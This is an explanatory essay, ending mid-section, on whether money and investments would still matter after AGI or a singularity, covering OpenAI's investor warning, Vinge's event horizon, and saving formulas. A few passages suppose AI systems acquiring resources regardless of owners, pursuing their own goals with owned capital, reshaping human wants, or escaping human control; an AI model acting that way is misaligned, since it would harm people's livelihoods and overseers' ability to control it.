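# Would money and investments still matter after a technological singularity?

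## What does it mean to say that money will stop mattering?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes technological change too fast or too strange for people to follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in 1993. Some people who expect a singularity conclude that saving, investing and owning things will lose their purpose. Others answer that resources stay limited in any future, so wealth held when the change comes could matter more than ever.

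Much of the dispute concerns a nearer event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. OpenAI (2024), the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. The transition is the period in which AI passes human ability at nearly all work. Savers want to know whether something they own before the transition will be of any use after it.

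### A warning to investors and a remark about retirement

The best-known official doubt about whether money will keep mattering appears in the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created this arm, which it called a "capped-profit" company, in 2019 to raise capital (OpenAI, 2019). Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Investors also agreed that OpenAI's charter came before their own financial stake. *OpenAI's Fault Lines* (Collins-Burke, 2025) quotes the agreement, which warned investors that they could lose their whole contribution and advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

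OpenAI said only that the role of money would be hard to know, not that money would become worthless. The sentence is also weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI really expected, because it appeared in a contract that put the mission ahead of profit, and a company has good legal reasons to lower its investors' expectations in such a document.

The warning is no longer on OpenAI's website. *Our structure* now describes a company reorganised in October 2025, in which all shareholders own "traditional stock" that gains value in proportion to the company's success. In December 2024, OpenAI had explained that it wanted to change its structure because it needed more capital than it had imagined, and investors at that scale wanted conventional equity. *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) quotes a further reason from the chief executive, Sam Altman,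 who said that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate but made less sense with many competitors. So investors wanted an uncapped share in a company that was trying to build AGI. It is harder to tell whether they expect money to matter after AGI, since they could sell their shares before then.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was blunter. In an interview released in January 2026 on *Moonshots*, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's podcast, he told listeners not to "worry about squirreling money away for retirement". In The Singju Post's transcript (2026), he then says that it won't matter in 10 or 20 years. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) punctuates the remark so that the 10 or 20 years refer to when the listener retires, which leaves no date for when saving will stop mattering.

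Musk said that saving would be irrelevant "if any of the things that we've said are true". Those things included humanoid robots outnumbering people and machines having more intelligence than all humans combined. Diamandis explained that "either we're not going to be here" or services would provide everyone with a home, health care and entertainment. The co-host, Dave Blundin, said that nobody could predict how events would unfold. Musk agreed, and said he did not know what happens after the "event horizon". He was borrowing the physics term for the boundary of a black hole, beyond which no light gets out, to describe the singularity as a limit of prediction.

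In a few sentences, the three men had suggested that savers might be dead, that they might already have everything they need, and that nobody can say what will happen. These are different reasons not to save, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### What money does, and what an investment is

*What is money*, by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, lists three functions of money. Money is a medium of exchange, which people accept as payment, so someone who has eggs and wants water doesn't need a chain of trades to get it. It is a unit of account, the common measure in which sellers state prices. It is also a store of value, which lets people earn today and spend later.

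Using money as a common measure of value reduces the number of prices an economy needs. Without money, *n* goods form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs its own rate of exchange. In the Bundesbank's example, ten goods need 45 rates. A thousand goods would need 499,500 rates without money, but only a thousand prices with it.

Anything that people generally accept can do these jobs, and a country can replace its money without wiping out what people own. *Money*, an explainer from the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of Turkey, which removed six zeros from its currency in 2005, so that 1,000,000 liras became 1 lira overnight. Brazil introduced a new currency, the real, in 1994. Musk himself forecast a replacement earlier in the *Moonshots* interview, when he said that the future currency would essentially be "wattage", meaning electrical power. Wattage would be money if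 people used it to price and pay for goods.

Most wealth is not money. According to CORE Econ's *Unit 6 The financial sector*, a chapter of an economics textbook, the money that the public holds in a modern economy consists of bank deposits, notes and coins. Houses and company shares are not money. Musk drew this distinction in June 2026, when SpaceX's first public sale of shares lifted his net worth above $1.1 trillion. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant'*, reports that Diamandis pointed out the irony of growing so rich just as money was about to lose its value, and that Musk agreed. Asked separately about being a trillionaire, Musk replied that the figure represented "some percentage ownership in companies" and was not sitting in a bank account.

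A percentage of a company is a claim, meaning a right, enforceable today, to receive money, goods or a share of profits later. Investing means giving up spending now in exchange for such a claim. For example, someone who spends $1,000 on shares gets a right to part of the company's future earnings. Economists use "capital" to mean the productive things behind these claims, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres, and often the claims themselves. The real return, which is the gain after inflation, matters to investors because it measures how much more they can buy. If a fund grows by 7 per cent in a year when prices rise by 3 per cent, its owner can buy about 3.9 per cent more.

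Falling prices, by contrast, make savings more valuable, which is a problem for Musk's explanation. In the interview, he guessed that AI would raise the output of goods and services faster than the supply of money, so prices would drop. If output grows tenfold while the amount of money doubles, and people spend it at the same pace as before, average prices fall to a fifth of their old level. A saver with $10,000 in cash can then buy what used to cost $50,000. Concluding that savings won't matter requires the further assumption that people will already have all they want, which is a claim about human wants rather than about prices or money.

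### Four claims in one sentence

"Money won't matter" can mean at least four things:

1. Money and prices will disappear.
2. Governments, courts and companies will not honour the claims that people hold today.
3. They will honour those claims, but extra wealth will do little for its owner.
4. Nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, so planning for it is pointless.

Musk made the strongest version of the claim that money will disappear in late 2025, on another podcast, *People by WTF*. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, quotes him as saying that "money disappears as a concept", because a world where anyone can have anything no longer needs money as a "database for labor allocation". Royle objected that something must still decide who gets the larger home in the better location. But even if Musk is right and an AI planner hands out goods directly, the planner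 could still respect old holdings. Someone who had owned one per cent of a mining company might receive one per cent of its metal, and someone who had owned a house on the coast might keep it. This world would have no prices, yet every claim would be honoured, a larger holding would bring its owner more of something worth having, and the government might have published the scheme years in advance.

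If a government cancelled all existing shares and pensions on a date announced long before, and gave every citizen an equal number of new shares, savers would lose their old claims. But shops would still charge for goods, money would work as it always did, and people would be as keen as ever to have more of it.

A claim can also end under the terms of its own contract, without any seizure. Under the terms that Crouse described in September 2025, Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology, and other commercial terms between the companies, would end once OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights would therefore have expired just when they might have become most valuable. The companies have since changed their agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which the programmer Simon Willison took in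 April 2026 to mean that the AGI clause was gone.

The claim that extra wealth will do little rests on marginal utility, which is how much one more unit of spending adds to a person's wellbeing. An extra $10,000 a year transforms the life of someone who lives on $20,000 and is barely noticeable to someone who lives on $20 million. Under post-scarcity, where ordinary goods are so cheap that nobody need go without them, everyone would be somewhat closer to the second person's position. Even if courts enforced every contract and companies paid every dividend, just as economists had forecast, a large fortune would buy its owner little that a neighbour with no savings lacked. Musk's talk of a universal "you can have whatever you want" income is a version of this claim. So is part of the case against saving made by Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, which does not require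 money to disappear.

The claim that nobody can know the future describes what people know today and leaves open what the future will be like. Money may turn out to circulate as before, with every share certificate still valid and wealth as useful as ever. The claim would still have been correct if nobody had grounds to expect that outcome. It is also hard to reconcile with the other three claims, because those are forecasts. Someone who cannot see past the event horizon has no basis for saying that retirement savings will be irrelevant after it, though Musk made both claims in quick succession.

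Even if nobody can know whether money will matter, it doesn't follow that planning is pointless. People insure their houses without knowing whether they will burn, though the comparison is limited because they know roughly how often houses burn, and there is no record of past singularities to consult. OpenAI warned investors that the role of money was hard to know, but it didn't say that planning was pointless, and it raised money from them for a plan to build AGI.

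### What an investment must survive

These claims matter to savers because of what they imply for particular holdings. A 45-year-old might put $10,000 into a stock fund, planning to live on it 20 years later. The fund will be useful only if four conditions hold.

The owner must be alive, or must have left the fund to someone who is. The companies must still exist and pay their shareholders, somebody must keep a record of who owns what, and the state must enforce the owner's claim without taxing most of it away. The owner must then be able to exchange the claim for something, through money, barter or a planner's allotment. Finally, the owner must want that thing more than whatever the $10,000 would have bought at 45.

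The first two conditions either hold or fail, more or less, while the last two are matters of degree. A rough formula for the worth of saving one unit of spending, compared with spending it now, is

*V* = *s* × *h* × *R* × *m*

Here *s* is the chance that the owner lives, and *h* is the chance that others honour the claim if the owner lives. *R* is the quantity of goods the claim then buys for each unit given up today, and *m* is the wellbeing that one more unit of spending brings at that later date, as a fraction of what it brings now. Saving beats spending when *V* is greater than 1.

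Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 0.9 and *h* is 0.7, so their product is 0.63. If the fund only doubles in real terms (*R* = 2), saving is worthwhile only if *m* is above about 0.79, meaning that an extra unit of spending must be nearly as valuable to the saver in 20 years as it is today. If an AI boom multiplies the fund by 20, *m* need only exceed about 0.08. Two people can therefore agree about the risks of death and confiscation and still reach opposite conclusions, because one expects enormous returns and the other expects to have no use for them.

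If any of the four numbers is zero, the whole product is zero. Human extinction or a complete cancellation of old claims would have that effect. The disappearance of money alone would not, because *R* counts goods rather than dollars, and a shareholder could still receive metal or electricity. Complete satiation would make *m* zero, but only for someone who wants nothing more for themselves or for other people. All four numbers are hard to estimate, which is awkward for a saver, but that uncertainty doesn't mean that any of them is zero or that *V* is small.

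The numbers also depend on each other. A war over AI could both kill the owner and destroy the register of shares, which is why *h* covers only the cases in which the owner lives. The link between *R* and *m* is a bigger problem. A fund is most likely to multiply by 20 in a world where machines produce huge quantities of goods, and extra spending may be worth least in that world. Multiplying average returns by their average usefulness will therefore probably make saving look better than it is.

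## Can anything be predicted beyond an event horizon?

Estimating those four numbers requires some knowledge of the world after the transition. People who describe the singularity as an event horizon deny that anyone can have that knowledge. Their argument goes back to Vernor Vinge, though he later defended a weaker version than many who repeat it.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that technology would create minds greater than human ones, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to speed up sharply afterward. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can simulate "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would outpace people in the same way, and they could use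 this advantage to design still better minds.

Speed alone would not make the results incomprehensible. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running at high speed, from "strong superhumanity", which is different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind would not reach human insight however fast it ran. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. He thought our ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume separate, lasting minds. Ownership seems to need the same assumption, since a shareholder register is of little use if one shareholder has become three people or merged with another.

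Vinge first met the problem as a science-fiction writer. He once tried a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", according to Vinge's account in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*. By 1993, he thought that science-fiction writers were running into "an opaque wall across the future". But a saver needs to know much less than a novelist, who has to decide what a superhuman character does on every page. The saver may only need to know whether a share will still entitle its owner to something worth having.

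Vinge didn't treat the future after the singularity as completely unpredictable either. In the same paper, he discussed mass unemployment, human extinction and immortality, and wrote that people were still free to set the "initial conditions". That freedom would be useless if nobody could guess what any of the conditions would lead to.

### The 1998 debate

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could then join two weeks of debate on a mailing list.

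One of the thirteen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complained that people were using the word "singularity" for separate claims. Very fast change and superintelligence could both arrive in a world that people had largely foreseen. Unpredictability was a further and very strong claim, because it meant that nobody could obtain knowledge of the world after the singularity. Bostrom pointed out that anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't tell which actions would help. His point makes the strong claim awkward for anyone who also campaigns for safer AI, though it doesn't prove that the future is knowable.

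Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that its creators could choose its values, so the world would probably settle into one of a few states, each ideal by the values of whoever was most influential at the time. And he thought that if several independent agents competed, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. This last forecast is the most useful for an investor, but Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing agents. If one decision-maker controlled everything, a saver would need to know what that decision-maker valued, and market economics would be little help.

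Anders Sandberg, a researcher who also took part, had noticed the same confusion. He distinguished a transcension, in which people become something unknowable, from an inflexion point, at which progress stops accelerating and starts to slow, and from a prediction horizon, which exists only because of what present-day people don't know. He thought the transcension the most dangerous version, because people used it to end discussions, much as believers do with "It is the Will of God". Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, later counted nine meanings of the word, and some of them involve no mystery at all. In one simple model of an inflexion point, knowledge *X* grows at the rate

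*X*′(*t*) = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*

where *K* is the most that anyone could ever know and *r* sets the pace. Growth is fastest when *X* reaches half of *K*, and then it fades. Someone who knew *r* and *K* could predict the whole curve, including the part after the "singularity".

In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Vinge (1998) retreated to two points. He wrote that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This left the form of the post-human world entirely open, and he said he liked to speculate about it. In his replies to the commentators, he called this the mild form of his claim and admitted that, although his intuition still favoured the strong form, he had no decisive argument for it. He also explained that he had chosen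 the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed. On that reading, reaching a singularity does not rule out prediction with a better model.

Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of people facing posthumans with goldfish facing people. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and that groups of people already manage systems that no single member understands. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities" rather than ending at a sharp horizon. After reading Vinge's replies, Hanson accepted in *Singularity* (1998) that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and concluded that they really disagreed about timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants' world may be very hard to imagine in a billion years, but Vinge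 thought that this much change could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

For savers, timing is the most important question in the debate, because nobody needs to adjust a pension for changes a billion years away. Hanson doubted that the change would be fast. He noted that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years without human brains running any faster, and that computers had become vastly quicker over the previous century without much effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney replied that there might not yet have been enough computing power to make a difference. His answer seems to merit more weight than Hanson gave it, because computers in 1998 were tools for researchers and did not do the research themselves.

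Another disagreement was over how much a superintelligence would depend on people. The philosopher Max More argued that it would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others" to change the world drastically, so change would come as a surge and have to work through existing institutions. Vinge, answering a similar point from the physicist Gregory Benford, thought it plausible that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people they left behind. If More is right, people who own assets now will have something that AI needs, at least for a while.

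### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky was the most uncompromising contributor in 1998. He wrote that human civilisation would not survive the singularity and that even the assumptions of game theory might fail, because there might no longer be limited resources or more than one agent. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separated the claims more carefully. He sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

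The Event Horizon school's core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, making the future much weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrated the reasoning with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level. By the same reasoning, nobody could foresee a superhuman mind's actions without being just as intelligent.

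The premise about chess is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, yet they knew that it would try to win and that it would beat nearly anyone. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their play apart, so he would predict the same move for both men in any given position, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

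Arbital has a more precise version. Suppose you give a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which is best, you give each one 5 per cent, and RandomBlue plays each one 5 per cent of the time. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes an odd move, it has probably seen something you missed, while an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

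This disproves the claim that we can know nothing about minds greater than our own, but it is less comforting for savers. They want to know what will happen to their own savings, which is like asking whether a particular pawn will still be on the board at the end of the game. That depends on the moves, so it is hard to predict even if you know that Deep Blue will win. Chess also has fixed rules and a goal that everybody knows, and we don't know what goals a superintelligence would have.

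We may be able to predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. If we found an alien machine that collected energy and distributed it efficiently, we could recognise it as the work of an intelligent designer without knowing what it was for, because energy is useful for many purposes. AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it gives some reason to expect AI systems to seek resources whatever their goals. They might or might not pay the present owners for those resources.

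Finney also defended crude prediction by pointing out that insects cope fairly well with people without understanding them. He was answering the common claim that we will understand posthumans no better than insects understand us. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, some of whom do try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for a very long time. But the comparison is encouraging only up to a point. Natural selection had millions of years to fit insects to large animals, and even so, a butterfly's habit of avoiding them doesn't help when somebody builds a car park over its meadow. Savers have had no practice with superintelligence, and a change to the rules of ownership could leave them just as unprepared.

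### Ten assumptions at 60 per cent each

In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that most economic models of the world after AGI are irrelevant or misleading. This matters if economic rationality is one of the better tools for predicting what lies beyond the horizon. Economists reduce a complicated reality to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually correct, he wrote, but the hard part is choosing what to leave out, and economists learned to make that choice in an economy run by humans.

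Economists assume that people do the consuming. Profits matter because they go to owners and workers, who then spend them. If AI systems owned capital and pursued their own goals, their spending would be consumption too, and the economy could boom without people getting any more goods or services. Economists also usually treat people's wants as fairly stable, but far more capable machines might be able to change them. Kulveit compared humans among such machines to a five-year-old among adults. Parents can often change what a child wants just by pointing out consequences or suggesting something new.

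Market models also need a countable set of buyers and sellers, but it isn't obvious how to count programs that can copy themselves, split and merge. Economists separate capital, which people can own and accumulate, from labour, which learns, makes decisions and can't be owned. An AI worker would have features of both. Kulveit added that most models assume secure property rights.

A theory can be true but useless because of a hidden assumption. According to the theory of comparative advantage, even a worker who is worse than everyone else at every task can find something to trade, because the better workers have limited time and must give up one job to do another. An AI system that can start another copy of itself can do both jobs for only the cost of running the copy. Kulveit noted that the theory would still hold if the price of human labour fell to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage,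 which would be a tenth of a cent an hour if the minimum wage were $10.

He then did a calculation. Suppose an analysis depends on ten assumptions, any of which could reverse its result, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. This treats the assumptions as independent, which they probably aren't. If they all stood or fell together, the chance would be 60 per cent. If they tended to exclude one another, it could be zero, and Kulveit thought that some economists do combine assumptions that fit together badly. The figure of 60 per cent is also only an illustration.

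Even on Kulveit's numbers, detailed forecasts of every kind are unlikely to be right. Ten independent assumptions, each either right or wrong, give 1,024 possible combinations. The combination in which all ten hold is still the most likely, at 0.6 per cent, and each combination in which only one fails has a chance of about 0.4 per cent. So someone who rejects the standard model for a specific story about the end of money has usually chosen a less likely story. A forecast that depends on only two of the assumptions has a 36 per cent chance, and some conclusions hold under many different combinations.

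A commenter on Kulveit's post similarly objected that models predicting explosive growth, or a shrinking share of income for workers, did not seem to depend on whether AI systems consume or influence what people want. Kulveit replied that the problem affected almost all academic writing on the subject, and named Anton Korinek as an economist who avoids it. The commenter has a point about growth, but savers also need to know who will receive the output and how much they will want it. In the formula for the worth of saving, the weak assumptions most undermine *h*, the chance that others honour a claim, and *m*, the usefulness of extra spending.

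In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek expects output to grow much faster if machines can do all valuable work, because human labour would no longer hold production back. He has heard predictions of 20 or 50 per cent growth a year, and says of these numbers, "I have no idea". Over 20 years, an economy would become 38 times as large at 20 per cent a year, and more than 3,000 times as large at 50 per cent. Korinek suggests asking how long robots and server farms would take to double their own number. If they took five years, growth would be about 15 per cent a year.

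Korinek is equally unsure what would limit production once labour no longer did. It might be energy or certain rare earths, but no candidate seems obvious to him. This is frustrating for investors, because he also says that whatever becomes the bottleneck will be the most valuable thing to own.

### What looks more and less predictable

These forecasts run roughly from the safest to the least safe:

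1. AI will have to obey the laws of physics, as people do.
2. AI systems that pursue goals will want energy and materials, since almost any goal requires them.
3. Output will rise a great deal if machines can do nearly all work, including building more machines. A war or a deliberate halt could prevent this.
4. If many companies or AI systems compete, they will respond to costs and opportunities in roughly the way that economists expect. This is much less safe than it looks, because one of them might win outright.
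5. Growth will reach some particular rate, and some particular resource will become the bottleneck. Anyone who names either is mostly guessing.
6. Laws, taxes and ownership will take some particular form. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to say that useful prediction was impossible, was not sure that anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions. Such forecasts are hard enough in the society we already have.
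7. People will want certain things and not others after living for years among machines that can change their minds.
8. A particular company or fund will survive and pay its owners. This depends on nearly everything above it in the list, and it is what most savers would like to know.

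## If the future is unknown, is it better to save or to spend?

People who agree that nobody can foresee the world after a singularity draw opposite conclusions about saving. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, advised readers in their thirties or younger that spending a dollar now is usually better than keeping it until after 2050. When a reader objected, the post's author replied that the value of money so far ahead is very uncertain and that most people prefer certainty, which favours spending on present experiences. Allison Schrager, in a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), also wrote that nobody knows for sure what AI will do, but she concluded that people should keep saving because the purpose of saving is to "hedge against an uncertain future".

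The answer depends on what is uncertain. People have less reason to save if they doubt that a saved dollar will buy anything, but more reason if they doubt that they will still have wages, because they may badly need the money. A singularity could make both doubtful at once, so ignorance alone favours neither saving nor spending. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey noted that inventions have similarly conflicting effects. They give people new needs, which is a reason to save, but they also make income easier to obtain, which makes saving less urgent.

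### A rule for one more unit

Spending one more unit today brings a saver the marginal utility of her present consumption, *u*′(*c*₀). If she saves the unit instead, some future *i* arrives with probability *pᵢ*. In that future, others honour a share *hᵢ* of her claim, and each honoured unit has turned into *Rᵢ* units of goods. Each of those goods brings her *u*′(*cᵢ*), the marginal utility of someone who already consumes *cᵢ*. She multiplies these numbers for each future, adds up the products, and discounts the total by a factor *β* for impatience. She should save one more unit if

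*β* × Σ *pᵢ* *hᵢ* *Rᵢ* *u*′(*cᵢ*) > *u*′(*c*₀)

If the total is smaller than *u*′(*c*₀), she should spend more. The total comes from applying the earlier formula for the worth of saving to each possible future. The formula has no separate term for uncertainty. When a saver becomes less sure of the future, she spreads her probabilities more widely, and the total can rise or fall depending on which futures become more likely.

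Suppose that her wellbeing rises with the logarithm of her consumption, so each doubling adds the same amount. Marginal utility is then 1/*c*, and someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much from an extra unit. She consumes 1 today, she is not impatient (*β* = 1), and she can imagine four futures:

| Future | Probability | Share honoured | Real return | Consumption then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
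| Ordinary | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| Abundance for all | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.03 |
| Claims void or owner dead | 0.2 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Wages gone, claims honoured | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.00 |

The total is about 2.56. Spending the unit today would bring her 1, so she should save more. Nearly four fifths of the total comes from the future without wages, which she thinks has a 10 per cent chance. If she lowers that chance to 1 per cent and adds the other 9 percentage points to the future in which claims are void, the total falls to about 0.76, and she should spend more. The answer changes when the future without wages has a chance of about 2.2 per cent, and hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the chance is 1 per cent or 3.

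The two answers differ less in practice than the totals suggest. In the first case, she should stop after saving about 11 per cent of her present consumption, because those savings would already raise her consumption in the no-wage future from 0.5 to about 1.6. In the second case, she should spend only about 2.5 per cent more than she does now.

The second case also shows the size of the error, mentioned earlier, of multiplying average returns by their average usefulness. In this case, others honour her claim with probability 0.71. When they do, her return averages about 5.5 and her marginal utility averages about 0.41. Multiplying all three numbers gives about 1.6, so she would save when she should spend.

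*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) gives the loss of wages a similar role in a model of stock prices. In this model, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. Because the household dislikes losses more than the saver above, an extra unit of consumption becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to it. The dividends of AI companies also rise to 3.2 times their old level, which makes them about ten times as valuable to the household in total. A 1 per cent chance of a singularity is then enough to roughly double the price of AI stocks relative to other stocks with the same dividends. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen's preface lists errors in it, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the mechanism is simple enough to check by hand.

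### Kokotajlo's case against saving

Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that saving money to spend after AGI is a bad strategy. Each of the three parts of his argument can be expressed in terms of the rule.

After AGI, a planner might run the economy by command, without money. This lowers *h* only if the planner ignores what people owned before.

Even if money survives, what people own before AGI may have little to do with what they own afterward. Humans might lose control of the AI systems, or a war might kill the saver. The people in control might redistribute wealth to make society more equal, or they might reward people favoured by the leaders of the AGI project. Each of these possibilities makes it more likely that *h* is zero or close to it.

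Finally, even savings that keep their full value may be of less use to their owner. Kokotajlo expects small sums to satisfy most personal wants in a world where a planet might cost what a house costs today. This lowers *u*′(*c*), as in the future of abundance for all. (He also thinks that money can influence the future more cheaply now than later, which is a reason to give it away rather than to spend it on oneself.)

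The three parts of Kokotajlo's argument cover the void and abundant futures in the table, but not the future that made saving worthwhile, in which the saver has lost her wages but still owns something of value. Someone certain that AGI will arrive before she retires would give the ordinary future a probability of zero. With the returns and consumption in the table, saving would still be worthwhile for her if the future without wages had a chance of about 5 per cent. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore depends on that future being unlikely. He may be right that it is, since a society rich enough to pay shareholders ten times their money could easily support people without wages, but applying the rule requires an estimate of how likely it is to do so.

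One reader replied that people should plan for long-lasting futures that they can affect. On this view, savers can mostly ignore futures in which everyone soon dies, unless those make up most of the probability. Another reader said that people could do little about the first two parts of the argument anyway. Kokotajlo answered that savers should still discount their savings by the probability of those outcomes, even if they can't do anything about them.

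Kokotajlo is right about the principle. A saver choosing between two funds can ignore the futures in which she dies, because neither fund is any use to her then. If she is choosing between a fund and a holiday, those futures matter, because she will have had the holiday even if she dies later. The first reader, who accepted that such futures make saving less valuable, has a fair point about how much they matter. In the table, a further independent risk of death would have to exceed 61 per cent to bring the total of 2.56 below 1. A small risk would do the same for someone whose total was only just above 1.

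David Denkenberger has suggested a rule of thumb that goes further than discounting for death. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, his 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that people estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise have saved. The saver in the table would save 40 per cent of the normal amount. This treats savings as useless in every future with transformative AI, including the one in which she needs them most. Denkenberger knew that the rule was too simple. He mentioned that governments might provide too little basic income or none, and that his initial calculations pointed to saving somewhat more than the rule suggests. He also made an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon, a group that could become very large.

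### How danger and growth affect saving

The table puts everything after today at a single later date. Ramsey's method deals with saving from one moment to the next. Suppose a saver postpones one unit of spending for a short time Δ*t* and earns interest at a yearly rate *r*, so she can then spend 1 + *r*Δ*t*. Three things make this later spending worth less to her:

- Impatience lowers its worth at a rate *δ* a year.
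- She may die before she can enjoy it, and *λ* is her yearly risk of death.
- She may be richer by then. If her consumption grows at a rate *g*, and each extra 1 per cent of consumption lowers her marginal utility by *σ* per cent, then her marginal utility falls at a rate *σg*.

If the interest more than makes up for these losses, she gains by postponing a little more spending. If it falls short, she gains by spending sooner. She is content with her plan only when they balance:

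*r* = *δ* + *λ* + *σg*

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. Here *σ* measures how much she dislikes unequal consumption between her present and future selves, and it equals 1 for logarithmic utility. Ramsey's own model had no risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) explains that a risk of extinction acts as a discount rate on later wellbeing.

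If impatience and the risk of death are each 1 per cent a year, *σ* is 1, and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the saver needs 4 per cent interest. If she expects AI to raise her consumption by 20 per cent a year instead, she needs 22 per cent. If she expects 2 per cent growth but a 10 per cent yearly risk of death, she needs 13 per cent. Optimists and pessimists about AI therefore both have reason to spend now, unless they can get very high returns. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this reasoning to argue that real interest rates should be high if markets expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly.

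Higher danger and higher returns can also cancel out. For someone who lives forever on the income from capital and has no wages, the best share of income to save is

(*r* − *d*) / (*σr*)

where *d* is impatience plus the yearly risk of death. With *r* at 5 per cent, *d* at 3 per cent and *σ* at 1, the share is 40 per cent. If an AI boom doubled the return to 10 per cent and also doubled *d* to 6 per cent, the share would still be 40 per cent. Ramsey had noticed that only the ratio of the two rates matters. The formula gives absurd advice when *d* is tiny, such as saving 98 per cent of income when *d* is 0.1 per cent, so nobody should use it to plan a pension.

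In a paper on how much a nation should save, Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible." But he did discount the future in a talk to the Apostles, a private society, adding, "Nor is the present less valuable because the future is blank." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) endorse the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that Ramsey was describing his personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. A person deciding whether to save for her own old age can use a personal rate.

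An individual saver's decision depends on the growth of her own consumption, which may be very different from the growth of the economy. This difference has large effects in models built by the economist Caleb Maresca. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households value wealth partly for the strategic advantage it will bring after the transition, and they accept lower returns on productive capital to get it. Interest rates still rise well before any breakthrough. In a later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the risk-free interest rate instead falls to near zero, even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. Households in that model differ from one another, and a household that fears being left out of the boom has good reason to save even while the average household grows rich.

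### Uncertain income, returns and lifespans

Economists call saving in response to such fears precautionary saving. In *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, Heinzel and Peter trace the idea to John Maynard Keynes and John Hicks, and its first theoretical treatment to Hayne Leland and others in the late 1960s.

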